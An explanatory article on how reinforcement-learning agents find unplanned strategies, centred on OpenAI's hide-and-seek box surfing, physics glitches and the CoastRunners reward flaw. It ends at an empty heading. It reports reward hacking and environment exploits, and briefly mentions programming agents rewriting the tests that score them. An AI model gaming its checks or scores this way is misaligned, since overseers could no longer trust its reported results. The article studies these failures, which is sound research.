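# Emergent tool use and simulator exploits found by exploring reinforcement-learning agents

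## How a learning agent finds uses of its actions that nobody planned

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains software by trial and error. A program tries actions, a rule scores the results, and a training algorithm makes the actions that came before high scores more likely. Occasionally, such a program finds a use for its actions that its designers had not thought of. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a well-known case from simulated hide-and-seek. After about 380 million rounds, players began standing on a box and riding it across the floor to reach opponents who had walled themselves in. Nobody had programmed this "box surfing", and the score did not reward it directly. OpenAI wrote that some of the players' strategies were ones "we did not know our environment supported".

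The players had started out acting more or less at random, with no information about what a box is for. A learning system that knows little about the world may still find uses for a new control, because it can try the control so many times. A person who has never seen a crane will not get far by pulling its levers a few dozen times, but an RL program may pull them hundreds of millions of times.

### Commands, and what commands can do

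An *agent* is a program that observes an environment, acts in it and receives a score for the results. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes a cycle in which the agent passes its internal state to a *policy*, the policy picks an action, the environment sends back a new observation, and the agent updates its state. The policy is the rule for choosing actions. It is now usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters.

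The *reward* is the number that comes back at each step, and an *episode* is one run of the task from start to reset. In hide-and-seek an episode lasts 240 steps. After a preparation phase without reward, the hiders get +1 when all of them are out of sight and −1 when a seeker can see any of them, and the seekers get the opposite. Training aims at the policy π with the highest expected total:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T ]

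Here r₀ to r_T are the rewards at each step, and E is the average over all the ways an episode might go, since both the policy and the environment can be random.

OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an online course on reinforcement learning, defines the *action space* as the set of all valid actions in an environment. In Go, this is a finite list of moves, while for a robot it is usually a range of continuous values. A hide-and-seek player has just a few actions, which are moving, grabbing an object and locking an object in place.

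An *affordance* is something an agent can achieve with its actions in a particular environment, whether or not anyone planned it. An agent that can grab and move objects can barricade a doorway if the room contains a box, but not if the room is empty. Adding a ramp to the room creates many more affordances without changing the action space. Designers specify the commands, but they couldn't list every affordance of any interesting environment because there are too many possible sequences of commands. With only ten distinct commands per step, a 240-step episode would allow 10²⁴⁰ different sequences.

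Designers try to rule out the sequences of actions they don't want, but a simulated world enforces only the constraints they thought of and built in, as Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of surprising results from machine learning. The agent is bound only by what the software implements, whereas human players also bring constraints from common sense or from their experience with gravity.

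### From accident to habit

Training begins with a policy that is close to random. For each observation, the network assigns a probability to every command, and the program samples one command from those probabilities. The environment then advances one step and returns a reward, and the cycle repeats until the episode ends. Most of an untrained agent's episodes contain nothing useful, but occasionally the sampled commands happen to help. For example, a player might bump a box into a doorway and stay hidden a little longer than usual.

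The training algorithm then has to make that accident more likely next time. A large family of methods does it with the *policy gradient*, which is the direction in which to change the parameters so that the expected total reward rises fastest:

∇J = E[ ∇ log π(a | o) × Â ]

- **π(a | o)** is the probability that the policy gives to action *a* after observation *o*.
- **∇ log π(a | o)** is the change in the parameters that would raise the logarithm of that probability fastest. The logarithm is there for a reason. The gradient of log π equals the gradient of π divided by π, so a rare action gets a proportionally larger push on the few occasions when it occurs, which makes up for their being few.
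- **Â** is the estimated *advantage*: how much better the action turned out than the policy's average behaviour in the same situation. A positive advantage makes the action more likely and a negative one makes it less likely.
- **E** is again an average, this time over the actions that the agent actually took.

The hide-and-seek players learned by a refinement of this method, Proximal Policy Optimization, which keeps any single update from moving the policy too far.

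Suppose a network has a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing a particular command in some situation. It chooses the command, the reward is unusually high, and the update adds 1 to the network's raw score for that command. In the usual set-up, the odds of a command grow exponentially with its raw score, so they multiply by *e*, about 2.7, and the chance rises to roughly 2.7 in 1,000. Ten updates of that size would raise the original chance to about 96%. Real updates are much smaller, but they compound in the same way, because each rise in the probability makes the next success likely to come sooner.

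The formula makes an action more likely when the agent tries it and it scores better than the policy's average. It has no term for what the designers intended or whether the agent understands boxes. Existing skill matters only because it changes the probabilities of actions, so an agent with some skill will stumble on certain sequences sooner.

The same formula also shows when learning stops. An action that the agent never takes contributes nothing to the average, and if every attempt earns the same reward, no attempt has an advantage over the others. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models with RL, describes a run in which the task was far too hard for the model. Every attempt failed the check, and the reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 training steps. The algorithm learned from differences in reward between attempts in the same group, and there were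 no differences because every reward was zero.

A great deal therefore depends on *exploration*, which means trying actions whose results the agent cannot yet predict. In the basic policy-gradient method, exploration comes only from the policy's random sampling of actions. OpenAI's *Vanilla Policy Gradient* warns that the policy typically becomes less random during training, because the updates favour rewards it has already found, and that it may get stuck in mediocre behaviour. A common remedy is to add a small bonus for randomness in the policy. Baker and colleagues used one with a weight of 0.01.

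Evolutionary search can also find unplanned uses of actions, and it does so without a gradient. The program keeps a set of candidate policies or designs, copies them with random changes, scores the copies and carries the best into the next round. The random changes replace the random actions a reinforcement-learning agent uses to explore, and selection replaces the gradient update. Evolutionary search also needs some early partial success to build on. Dharna and colleagues report that the researchers Bird and Layzell, who used such a search to find an electronic oscillator, gave points for any measurable signal, including noise, so that selection could favor some candidates before any of them oscillated.

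### How rare is too rare

How long does an accident take to happen? Suppose a trick has a chance *p* of turning up in any one episode. The chance that it turns up at least once in *N* episodes is

1 − (1 − p)^N

For illustration, suppose a trick has a 1 in 100 million chance of appearing in any one episode. In a million episodes it has about a 1% chance of appearing, and a researcher who stopped there would almost certainly conclude that the environment does not allow it. The chance rises to 63% in 100 million episodes and about 98% in 380 million, a figure taken from hide-and-seek, even if the agent becomes no cleverer.

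The calculation treats *p*, the chance that the trick succeeds in a given episode, as fixed, but *p* changes during training. It falls as the policy settles into other habits and rises when the agent learns something that brings the trick within reach. A single success also doesn't mean the agent has learned the trick. If *p* is 1 in 100 million, 380 million episodes would contain about four successes on average, probably too few to make the trick a habit unless each success made the next one noticeably more likely. So when an agent does adopt a strange behaviour, something other than these rare successes had most likely already made the behaviour much less rare.

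Still, such behaviours are hard to find by testing. If a million test episodes pass without one, a tester can be 95% confident only that *p* is below about 3 in a million. At that rate, a training run of 380 million episodes could contain more than a thousand occurrences, enough for the agent to learn from. A better search algorithm can also make discovery more likely. Dharna and colleagues describe a loophole in the computer game NetHack that a stronger algorithm found after earlier ones had missed it.

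### Stepping stones

A rare trick usually becomes less rare through a series of easier ones. Suppose a trick takes three moves, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance, and earns a reward only when all three occur together. The joint chance is 1 in a billion, so the trick has a 0.1% chance of appearing even once in a million episodes.

If each of the three moves earns a small reward by itself, the agent finds the first after about 1,000 episodes on average. The updates make that move routine, and from then on the second has its own 1-in-1,000 chance in every episode. If each move takes 100 successes to become a habit, and we pessimistically assume that the agent's chances don't improve in the meantime, it learns all three in about 300,000 episodes. If it were rewarded only for completing all three together, collecting 100 successes would take about 100 billion episodes.

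Experiments with language models support this, with a qualification. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) trained a small model to find the path from the centre of a star-shaped network to a named tip. The network had ten branches of ten points each, and the untrained model never solved it. Four RL methods failed completely, including some designed to get more signal from scarce rewards. One of these judges each intermediate step by continuing from it several times and counting the successes. Because there were no successes, it rated every step as equally worthless. All four methods worked on a much easier version, which the model solved about 20% of the time before training.

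Prakash and Buvanesh got the model to solve the hard puzzle by mixing in an equal share of networks with five branches of five points. Without any change to the algorithm, the model learned to solve both kinds. Other easy puzzles did not help. When the easy networks had two branches, the model often tried only two branches before answering, too few for the hard puzzle's ten. When the easy networks had very short branches, it learned to look the answer up directly and never learned to backtrack. In both cases the reward levelled off near 0.5 because the model was solving only the easy half of the mixture. The easier puzzles have to require some of the skill that the harder ones need. This was one small model on one puzzle, so the result may not generalize, though Prakash and Buvanesh expect larger models to meet the same barrier on harder tasks.

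In that experiment, people designed the intermediate steps. For unplanned behaviour, the environment has to supply them, and it often does. A player that has learned to push boxes to build walls is far more likely to end up on top of a box than a player that has learned nothing. Some algorithms deliberately encourage this by rewarding novelty, because a state with a poor score may lead to one with a good score. How little an agent knows at the start is therefore a weak guide to what it can do later. It matters more whether a series of small steps, each rewarded separately, connects the two, and the designers may not know that such a series exists.

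### Why a simulated world holds surprises

Most agents that learn from scratch do so in simulation, because training can take more games than could be played in a real room (380 million for hide-and-seek). The simulation runs on a *physics engine*, software that computes motion and contact between bodies in small time steps. At each step, a typical engine adds up the forces on every body, computes the new velocities, moves each body a short distance, checks which bodies touch or overlap, and pushes the overlapping ones apart.

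Real motion is continuous, and this procedure only approximates it. A ball travelling at 20 metres per second in an engine that takes 100 steps per second advances 20 centimetres per step. A wall 10 centimetres thick can fall between two successive positions, and an engine that checks for overlap only at each step will let the ball through. Errors in adding up the motion can also create energy from nothing, which matters for simulated bodies that have to walk or jump. Shorter steps and extra checks reduce such faults but take more computing time, which matters a lot when training needs hundreds of millions of episodes.

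Other gaps come from how the designers chose to model something, rather than from numerical error. In hide-and-seek, the designers had the movement command apply a force to the player's body whether or not the player was standing on the ground. This simplification is harmless when the player is on the floor, but it lets a player on top of a box ride the box around.

Faults of either kind can sit in a simulator for years without causing problems, because ordinary use stays in the region where the approximation is good. An RL agent leaves that region by trying enormous numbers of odd angles and pointless collisions, and its updates reinforce whatever increases reward. OpenAI remarked after the hide-and-seek project that agents quite often find unintended ways to exploit an environment or its physics engine.

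### Flawed rewards and flawed environments

An *exploit* is a behaviour that earns reward through a feature of the task that the designers did not intend. Dharna and colleagues sort exploits by where the fault lies. In a *reward flaw*, the score rewards something other than what the designers wanted. An *environment flaw* is a bug, an omission or an unforeseen possibility in the world, and it can exist even when the score is sensible. The first usually calls for a new scoring rule and the second for repairs to the world.

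The standard example of a reward flaw comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent trained on the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Human players try to finish the course ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way round the track, yet it scored on average 20% more than human players did. The agent did not exploit a bug. The boat handled as it should and the game counted the points correctly, but the score did not measure progress in the race.

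Designers often have little choice but to reward something other than a task's true goal, because agents may reach that goal too rarely to learn from it. In NetHack, winning means fetching an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon and bringing it back up. A program can easily detect a win, but learning agents win so seldom that a reward for winning alone gives them no usable signal. Researchers therefore commonly train agents on the game's running score, which rewards smaller achievements along the way. Each of these intermediate rewards can also reinforce behavior the researchers did not want.

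Box surfing exploited the simulator rather than a flaw in the reward. The seekers were rewarded for seeing the hiders, and a seeker that surfs over a wall on a box does see them. Changing the reward would have removed the trick only if the new reward specifically penalised surfing, and a designer would have to know about surfing already to add that penalty.

The line between environment flaws and reward flaws is blurred, as Dharna and colleagues acknowledge. Even the circling in the boat race depended on the environment as well as the score. It would probably never have scored well if the targets had been laid out a little differently or there had been no lagoon. In another of their cases, agents learning to fight battles in the strategy game StarCraft II left the area where the training software controlled them, and the game's built-in AI took over and fought well on their behalf. This counts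 as an environment flaw because the researchers fixed it by closing the gap at the boundary. If they had instead subtracted points for leaving the area, the same behaviour would have counted as a reward flaw.

Flaws in the score are even harder to separate from flaws in the environment when agents work with software, because the scoring rule can be a file that the agent is able to edit. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) sorts exploits by what the model takes advantage of: surface features of an answer that happen to score well, the evaluator, or the surrounding environment of tools, logs and tests. A programming agent that rewrites the tests meant to check its work is exploiting the environment, but those tests also determine its score.

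Where the distinction between scoring flaws and environment flaws holds, it affects what designers can check in advance. They can read a scoring rule and ask what behaviour would maximise it, though the boat race shows that they must also consider the track. To find every environment flaw, they would need a full list of what the agent's actions can cause in that world. Adding a command lengthens this unwritten list even if the scoring rule stays the same.

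## Hide-and-seek: from building forts to surfing on boxes

Box surfing was the fifth of six strategies that OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents learned, and it became worth learning only because of the four before it. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, by Bowen Baker and his colleagues, describes all six strategies in order and the rules of the game.

### The arena and its rules

Each game has one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated arena with two ramps, three to nine boxes, and immovable walls. At least three of the boxes are long, which makes them good for barricades. The number of players and boxes, the starting positions and the layout of the walls vary from game to game, so memorising one good hiding place doesn't help. MuJoCo, a physics engine that robotics researchers often use, computes the motion.

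The engine treats each player as a ball, although OpenAI's videos show the players as smiling jelly figures. A player has three types of action and can use them all in the same step. It can *move* by applying a force along the floor and a twist that turns it. It can *grab* the nearest object, which stays attached to it while the command is on. It can also *lock* an object in place, and then only its own team can unlock it. Grabbing and locking work only on nearby objects in front of the player.

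The policy network takes numbers as input rather than images. It receives the positions and velocities of whatever is within a 135-degree cone in front of the player and not blocked from view. It also gets readings from 30 distance sensors around the player's body and the time left to prepare.

For the first 96 of an episode's 240 steps, the seekers cannot move and nobody scores. On each later step, every member of a team gets the same reward, the +1 or −1 described earlier. A player who strays too far outside an 18-metre square gets −10.

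Agents get no reward for touching a box or a ramp, so moving one is useful only if it helps an agent hide or seek. Baker and colleagues point out that in earlier experiments with tools, researchers had explicitly rewarded agents for using them.

### One network on both sides

OpenAI trained the players by *self-play*, in which a program learns by playing against itself. The same neural network controlled hiders and seekers, and its input included each player's team. Each player still acted only on its own observations. When Baker and colleagues gave every player a separate network, the same six strategies appeared, but after more games.

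After each batch of games, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) updates this network on the experience of both teams. A second network, the *critic*, predicts how much reward a player will collect from a given moment on, and PPO uses this prediction to judge whether an action turned out better than expected. During training the critic receives the state of the whole arena, including whatever the walls hide from the player, but it never chooses an action. PPO limits how much an update can gain by changing an action's probability. Once the probability of a successful action is 20% higher than it was during the games, raising it further gains nothing, and a similar limit applies to reducing the probability of a bad one.

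Hiders earn nothing during the preparation phase, but they can still learn from it because the algorithm counts later rewards towards earlier actions, with a discount of 0.2% per step. At the start of the game, a point that a hider earns on the first scoring step still counts for 0.998⁹⁶, or about 83%, of its value. Once the critic has learned that barricaded hiders do well, its prediction of future reward also rises as soon as a box slides into a doorway, so the algorithm can reinforce the push without waiting for the reward.

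Since one team's gain is always the other's loss, each improvement by one team changes which actions earn the other team reward. The competing agents thus keep creating new problems for one another. Baker and colleagues call this sequence of problems an *autocurriculum*, a term they take from Joel Leibo and others at DeepMind. In self-play, the problem of getting into a fort arises when the hiders build the first good one, so nobody designing the training has to think of forts in advance.

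The players found their strategies with standard learning methods, a world with movable objects, and a very large number of games. Baker told Thor Benson of the online magazine Inverse (2019) that about 4,000 games ran in parallel and that the whole run, nearly 500 million games, took five days. Wojciech Jaśkowski, a computer scientist at the Swiss company Nnaisense, saw "no groundbreaking methods" in the work, according to Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*. He meant this as a criticism, but the use of standard methods makes the experiment more informative about unplanned behaviour in general.

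### Six strategies

At first the players move at random. A hider loses a point for every step in which a seeker can see it, so the algorithm reinforces movements that take hiders out of view, and for seekers it reinforces movements that bring hiders into view. Soon the hiders run away and the seekers chase them. Neither side makes real use of the objects yet.

Running works less well as the seekers get better at chasing, so barriers become more valuable. After about 25 million games, the hiders start to build forts. They push boxes together or against walls and lock them, which stops seekers from dragging them out of the way. Hiders often fetch one box each and meet at the building site, which makes sense when the whole team shares the reward.

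Chasing doesn't work against hiders in a sealed fort, so the seekers now lose a point at every step. Ramps were of little use to the seekers when there was nothing to climb over, but now they are one of the few things in the arena that can change the score. Seekers still take another 75 million games to use them reliably. They have to drag a ramp to the fort, climb it and jump in, and dragging the ramp earns no reward by itself.

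The hiders need only 10 million more games to respond. They drag the ramps to the edge of the arena during the preparation phase, lock them there and build their fort somewhere else. They probably learned this quickly because they could already drag and lock boxes. Two hiders often don't have time to both go after ramps and still finish a fort. The World Economic Forum's *Clever hide-and-seek AIs learn to use tools and break the rules* (2019) describes how they divided the work, with one on "ramp patrol" while the other built. Baker and colleagues also trained players in a simpler arena with a single room in one corner, where nobody could lock a ramp. There the hiders pulled the ramp into the room and then blocked the doors.

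That brings the total to about 110 million games. Quanta Magazine reports that the researchers had expected the first four strategies and suspected that training had run its course. No new strategy appeared for roughly 270 million more games, or nearly three days at the pace Baker gave. The gap would be about 250 million games based on a separate measurement, in which the standard set-up took 132 million games to reach ramp defence.

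Then, after about 380 million games, the seekers began to surf on boxes. The hiders had locked the ramps so that the seekers couldn't move them, but the seekers could still climb them. A seeker drags a box to a locked ramp, climbs the ramp, steps onto the box and rides it to the fort. It needs the ramp because the boxes are too high to climb from the floor. From the top of the box it can see over walls, so it may start scoring before it reaches the fort.

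Surfing built on skills from earlier rounds. Seekers had learned to drag objects and climb ramps to get into forts, and the hiders' defence left ramps in predictable places at the edge. If the hiders had never learned to lock the ramps, the seekers would have had little reason to look for another way in, since dragging a ramp to the fort is simpler than surfing.

The hiders learned to counter surfing by locking the ramps and every box they were not using before they built. Quanta Magazine reports that they learned this after 458 million games, so they took about 70 million games to counter surfing, compared with 10 million to counter the ramps. With nine boxes and two ramps, a lone hider has fewer than nine steps per object, including the time to reach it. Baker and colleagues found that teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36% more. The hiders'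 average reward kept falling even after they discovered this defence, probably because the smaller teams often ran out of time. Surfing therefore kept working against some opponents until the end of training.

The researchers probably could not have detected surfing from the reward, which may change very little when two competing teams both improve. They also tracked how far boxes and ramps moved and how many were locked at the end. Fort building shows up clearly in these measurements, but surfing appears only as a slight rise in box movement after the preparation phase. Even if the researchers had noticed that rise, they would have had to watch the games to learn that the seekers were on top of the boxes.

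Baker and colleagues wrote afterwards that the arena would probably not produce any strategies beyond the six they had seen. They may well be right, but they had earlier believed the same about the first four, and they would have had no reason to change their minds if they had stopped training at 300 million games.

### How a seeker rides a box

A person standing on a crate cannot glide across a room by pushing against the crate. Their feet push it backwards and it pushes them forwards equally hard, so the two forces cancel for the person and crate together. Only an external force, such as a push from the floor or a wall, can set them both moving steadily in one direction. Walking works because the feet push against the floor.

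The movement command in hide-and-seek skips this step. The engine applies a force *F* directly to the player's body and no opposite force to any other object, so the command also works off the ground.

On the floor this looks like ordinary walking. On top of a box, the player can also use the grab command, which attaches it to the box underneath. The two then move as one body, and their acceleration *a* follows from the usual law of motion:

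(m_player + m_box) × a = F − f

The *m* terms are the two masses, and *f* is the friction between the box and the floor. As long as *F* is larger than *f*, the box slides and carries its rider along.

Three rules make box surfing possible: the force that moves a player acts everywhere, grabbing attaches the player to an object, and players can grab the object they are standing on. Each is a reasonable simplification. The force rule means the designers don't have to model legs, and a single grab command is much easier to learn to use than a pair of simulated hands. A designer could inspect the rules one at a time without noticing that together they let a player ride any box.

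### Whether surfing was a bug

Accounts of the experiment disagree about what to call surfing. Dharna and colleagues describe it as a bug in the physics simulator. In a Twitter post that The Sociable reproduces, OpenAI announced that its agents had learned to "break our simulated physics". The World Economic Forum article calls surfing "an unintended feature of the game world". Baker and colleagues list it among "small inaccuracies in the design of the environment" and mention inaccuracies of the physics simulation separately.

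The force rule supports the last two descriptions. MuJoCo received a force on a body attached to another body and computed the resulting motion. An error in the simulation should shrink or disappear as the simulation becomes more exact, but the seekers would surf just as well with shorter time steps and perfect arithmetic.

Surfing is a bug if the word covers anything in a program that its makers didn't want, but this bug is in the game's rules, so correcting the physics engine would not remove it. Allowing the force only when a player stands on the floor would stop surfing but also leave a seeker stuck halfway up a ramp. A narrower rule would forbid players to grab an object they are standing on. OpenAI adopted neither rule, left surfing in and reported it as the fifth strategy. The only countermeasure was the one the hiders learned.

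Baker and colleagues present the six strategies, including surfing, as evidence that competition can keep producing new skills, but they also list surfing among the unwanted behaviours that future environments should avoid. Without the force rule, which was a shortcut in the rules, surfing and the defence against it would both disappear, leaving only the four strategies that the team had expected.

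### Prisoners in the corner

A variant of the game also led to unexpected behavior that the rules allowed. Baker and colleagues scattered 50 food pellets in the middle of a walled arena with seven long boxes. Two seekers scored by collecting the pellets, and three hiders lost whatever the seekers gained. Each game lasted 200 steps. The hiders had the first 100 to themselves and could not move during the last 60, when the seekers could eat the food. The researchers hoped the hiders would build a large fort around the food.

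The hiders instead built a small fort around the seekers. While the seekers were immobile, two hiders pushed them into a corner. The third followed at a distance to leave its teammates a way out, then fetched a box to close the trap. The hiders also learned to use two boxes, which made it harder for the seekers to escape. The behaviour emerged after about 70 billion samples of play, and Baker and colleagues call it "completely surprising".

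The engine again worked correctly. The designers had prevented the seekers from moving themselves during the preparation phase, but other players could still push them. Walling in two seekers takes far less material than walling in 50 pellets, so the hiders' solution was arguably better than the one the researchers intended.

The variant also shows how a penalty can change a strategy without eliminating it. To keep the hiders near the food, the designers deducted a point from them for getting too close to the outer wall after the preparation phase. Without the penalty, the trap emerged in half the training, and one hider stayed inside with the trapped seekers. When the penalty applied throughout the game, the hiders stayed in the middle and used a long box as a pole to push the seekers into the corner, which took twice as much training as the original version.

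### Ramps through walls and into the air

Some of the players' other discoveries did rely on errors in the physics. Hiders learned to get rid of ramps by pushing them into a corner of the arena at just the right angle, which sent them through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. Engadget's *OpenAI experiment proves that even bots cheat at hide-and-seek* treats this as a glitch, which is accurate here because a solid ramp should not pass through a solid wall.

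OpenAI attributed it to MuJoCo's contact physics without giving details, but the cause is probably the step that pushes overlapping bodies apart. In a corner, a ramp presses on two walls at once while the player keeps pushing from behind. If the ramp overlaps a wall deeply enough, the shortest way out of the overlap may be on the far side, so the correction pushes the ramp outside instead of back in.

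Removing both ramps was better for the hiders than locking them. Seekers can still climb a locked ramp onto a box, but without ramps they can't get up because the boxes are too high. Removing the ramps would therefore prevent both ramp use and surfing, and hiders are already rewarded for it under the ordinary hide-and-seek score.

The seekers also learned to launch themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle, according to an OpenAI post that Tech Monitor reproduces. This case is harder to classify because a ramp does turn forward motion into upward motion, so some of the height may be legitimate. OpenAI grouped the launch with the hiders' trick as "ramp exploitation", according to Packt Hub's *Open AI researchers advance multi-agent competition by training AI agents*, but it mentioned contact physics only for the hiders. The collision with the wall probably adds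 speed that a real collision would not, though nobody seems to have published a measurement.

Baker and colleagues don't report fixing the contact physics. In the simpler one-room arena, they gave players a negative reward for taking an object outside. This removes the incentive for that trick, but objects can still pass through the wall, and the penalty doesn't cover other uses of the same error. For example, a seeker that launches itself into the air takes nothing out of the arena, so it isn't penalized. For the main arena, they describe a penalty only for players who leave, so a hider that pushes a ramp out while staying inside isn't penalized either.

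### An arena without an edge

The earliest versions of the game had no boundary, and hiders learned to pick up something large and run. According to Dharna and colleagues, they held a wall between themselves and the seekers and backed away indefinitely, and they always won because they had a head start. In OpenAI's own caption, as Packt Hub relays it, the hiders carry a box, and do so only "in rare cases". The accounts may describe different versions of the game, or "always" may apply only to hiders that had already learned the trick.

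The designers had imagined the game in a limited area but had not yet built the boundary. On an endless floor, running away behind a shield is a good way to hide, and it works without any unusual behavior from the physics engine or the movement rule.

Running away indefinitely also kept the agents from learning further strategies. A hider that can run forever doesn't need a fort, and without forts the seekers have no reason to learn to use ramps. The designers had to prevent endless running before the agents could develop the sequence of strategies that made the experiment famous.

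The designers kept players in the arena with outer walls and a penalty of 10 points for going too far out. Baker and colleagues varied the presence of the walls between games as part of the randomisation, and in a game without them only the penalty kept the hiders from running. The penalty was therefore probably more than a backup in case players escaped through the walls, which is what Dharna and colleagues suppose it was. It suits the purpose because a hider outside the limit loses far more than it could earn by staying hidden. The designers could set the penalty without foreseeing what a hider would carry or how it would run, since all of these escapes require leaving the area.

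## Hide-and-seek: what the discoveries depended on and how well they transferred

Seekers discovered box surfing in one particular set-up and might never have found it in a slightly different one. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker and colleagues ran *ablations*, repeating the training with parts of the set-up changed or removed. They also tested whether the trained players could use their skills outside the game.

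### Large batches and a critic that sees everything

Many of the ablations measure how long the players take to reach ramp defence, the fourth strategy, because training up to surfing takes almost three times as many games, so they are only indirect evidence about surfing. The standard run reached ramp defence after 132.3 million games, or 31.7 billion time steps, in 34 hours.

Training needed a large *batch*, the amount of play the algorithm averages over before each change to the network. Baker and colleagues counted batches in chunks of ten consecutive steps and normally used 64,000 chunks. With 32,000, the players needed more hours to reach ramp defence but hardly any more games. With 16,000 or 8,000, they never reached it. The paper says these runs "never converged", while OpenAI's blog post says only that they didn't get there "in the allotted number of episodes", so longer runs might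 have succeeded.

The likely reason is noise in the updates, which can hide the effect of a rare useful accident. A hider often stays hidden just because the seeker went the other way, and the algorithm reinforces whatever the hider was doing at the time. Larger batches average out more of this luck. The noise shrinks with the square root of the batch size, so an update from 8,000 chunks is about 2.8 times as noisy as one from 64,000.

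Larger networks also helped. The technology news site VentureBeat reports that increasing the network's size from 0.5 million to 5.8 million parameters reduced the number of games needed for learning by a factor of 2.2. The standard network had 1.6 million parameters.

The critic, the network that predicts future reward during training, mattered even more. When Baker and colleagues limited its view to what the player could see, the players learned to use ramps but, within the same computing budget, did not learn to defend against them. A hider in a fort can't see a seeker fetching a ramp behind the wall, so a critic with the same view can't distinguish a safe fort from one about to be breached. Its predictions are therefore a poor guide to whether locking the ramp a hundred steps earlier was a good idea.

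The critic, the algorithm that evaluated the players' actions, received complete information about where everything was. This also qualifies the claim that the players discovered everything from scratch, even though they started with no information about boxes.

Learning speed also depended on details of the game. Agents needed far more games to learn when each had its own lock instead of sharing one with its team, or when Baker and colleagues changed the minimum number of long boxes.

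### Why varied worlds helped

One might expect players to learn faster in a single fixed arena, where they can practise the same situation over and over. Baker and colleagues found that they learned fewer strategies as the arenas became less varied:

| Players per team | Boxes | Box shapes | Starting positions | Walls | Strategies learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9 | varied | varied | varied | 6 |
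| 1 | 3–9 | varied | varied | varied | 6 |
| 1 | 7 | fixed | varied | varied | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9 | varied | varied | none | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9 | varied | varied | none | 2 |
| 1 | 7 | fixed | varied | none | 2 |
| 1 | 7 | fixed | fixed | none | 2 |

In the fifth and sixth rows, the hiders ran away and carried boxes as movable shields.

Varying the arena can help because some arenas make a trick much easier to find by accident. Suppose that in a fixed arena the box starts far from the doorway, and a random player blocks the doorway with it once in 10 million games. If the starting positions vary, the box might start almost in the doorway in one game out of a hundred, and in those games the chance of blocking it might be 1 in 1,000. The player would then block the doorway by accident about once in 100,000 games, a hundred times as often as before. Once it has learned to block doorways in the easy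 arenas, it can extend the skill to harder ones.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023) later tested this idea more directly in *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning*. They stored situations from training and started 70% of games from one of them. Their method, SACL, favours situations where the predicted reward is changing quickly or where the two sides' predictions disagree, since players probably still have something to learn there. While the hiders were learning to build forts, SACL mostly started games with hiders already inside the room. When the seekers were learning to use ramps, it often put them next to the walls.

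In the simple one-room arena, agents trained with SACL learned all four strategies, from running to ramp defence, with half as much play as agents trained with ordinary self-play.

Chen, Xu and colleagues explain the advantage with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the first player scores only by winning *n* rounds in a row. A random player succeeds with probability (1/3)ⁿ, which is 1 in 59,049 for ten rounds. If training starts from the last round and works backwards, each round adds about the same amount of work, so the total grows in proportion to *n* instead of 3ⁿ. Varied starting positions in hide-and-seek give players some of this benefit by chance.

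Variety explains only part of the table. With walls, the players learned all six strategies even in one-against-one games with seven boxes of fixed shapes. The number of strategies dropped sharply when the walls were removed, which changed more than the amount of variety. A hider can use a wall as one side of a fort, or close off a room by putting a box in the doorway. Without walls, a lone hider has to build every side itself in 96 steps, and running away with a box may work better.

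No row of the table has walls that stay in the same place, so the table can't separate the effect of having walls from the effect of changing them each game. The one-room arena provides a little evidence, because players there learned the first four strategies even though only the doors moved and the inner walls stayed fixed. For those four, having walls probably matters more than changing them.

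### When food was worth a fort

Small changes in the rules also changed what the players built. In one variant, hiders earned extra reward by eating five food pellets in the middle of the arena, but only while every hider was hidden. They learned to build their fort around the food. The amount they ate rose as their forts improved, levelled off when the seekers learned to use ramps, and rose again once the hiders could defend against ramps.

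In a harder version, each pellet disappeared when a hider reached it, and a new one appeared somewhere else in a central square. A useful fort therefore had to enclose the whole square. The hiders learned to build one after about 15 billion samples when the square's sides were a sixth as long as the arena's, and after 45 billion when they were a fifth as long. When they were a quarter as long, the hiders ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves.

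This makes it less surprising that the hiders boxed the seekers into a corner in the third food game, because the food there was spread over a much larger square. The designers could have predicted from the earlier variants that the hiders were unlikely to build a giant fort, but they would have had to guess what the hiders would do instead.

### Competition compared with curiosity

In hide-and-seek, opponents give an agent a reason to learn about boxes. Researchers can also reward an agent directly for encountering something new, which is called *intrinsic motivation*. Baker and colleagues tried two such rewards in the same kind of arena, without the game.

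The first, *count-based exploration*, keeps count of how often each state *S* has occurred, N(S), and pays the agent

r = 0.1 / √N(S)

The first visit to a state earns a reward of 0.1 and the hundredth earns 0.01. The results depend heavily on what counts as a state. When the state included only the boxes' positions on the floor, the agent travelled around and moved the boxes a lot. When it also included the boxes' rotation and speed, the agent moved them much less. Box movement was also low when the state included everything that one to three agents could observe.

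The program divided each measurement into 30 ranges, so the two coordinates of a box have 900 combinations. Adding an angle and two speeds raises that to about 24 million. These figures are only illustrative, because the program compressed the measurements before counting. With so many states, an agent can keep finding new ones by jiggling a box in place. If the agent's own position and view also count, it can find new states without touching a box.

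The second reward, *random network distillation*, measures how unfamiliar an observation is without explicit counting. A network with fixed random parameters converts each observation into 64 numbers, and a second network learns to predict them. Its predictions are worse for unfamiliar observations, and the agent's reward is the prediction error. With full observations, this worked slightly better than counting.

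Baker and colleagues conclude that competition scales better, because novelty rewards work well only if somebody first picks out the interesting features by hand. I think the evidence supports this only for these two rewards in this arena. But competition also needed hand-picked ingredients, including shared locks, enough long boxes and walls. The comparison also measures how far agents and objects move, which is only a rough indicator of useful behaviour. For example, hiders who lock every box before the seekers can move are using the boxes very well, even though the boxes then stay still.

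### Five tests outside the game

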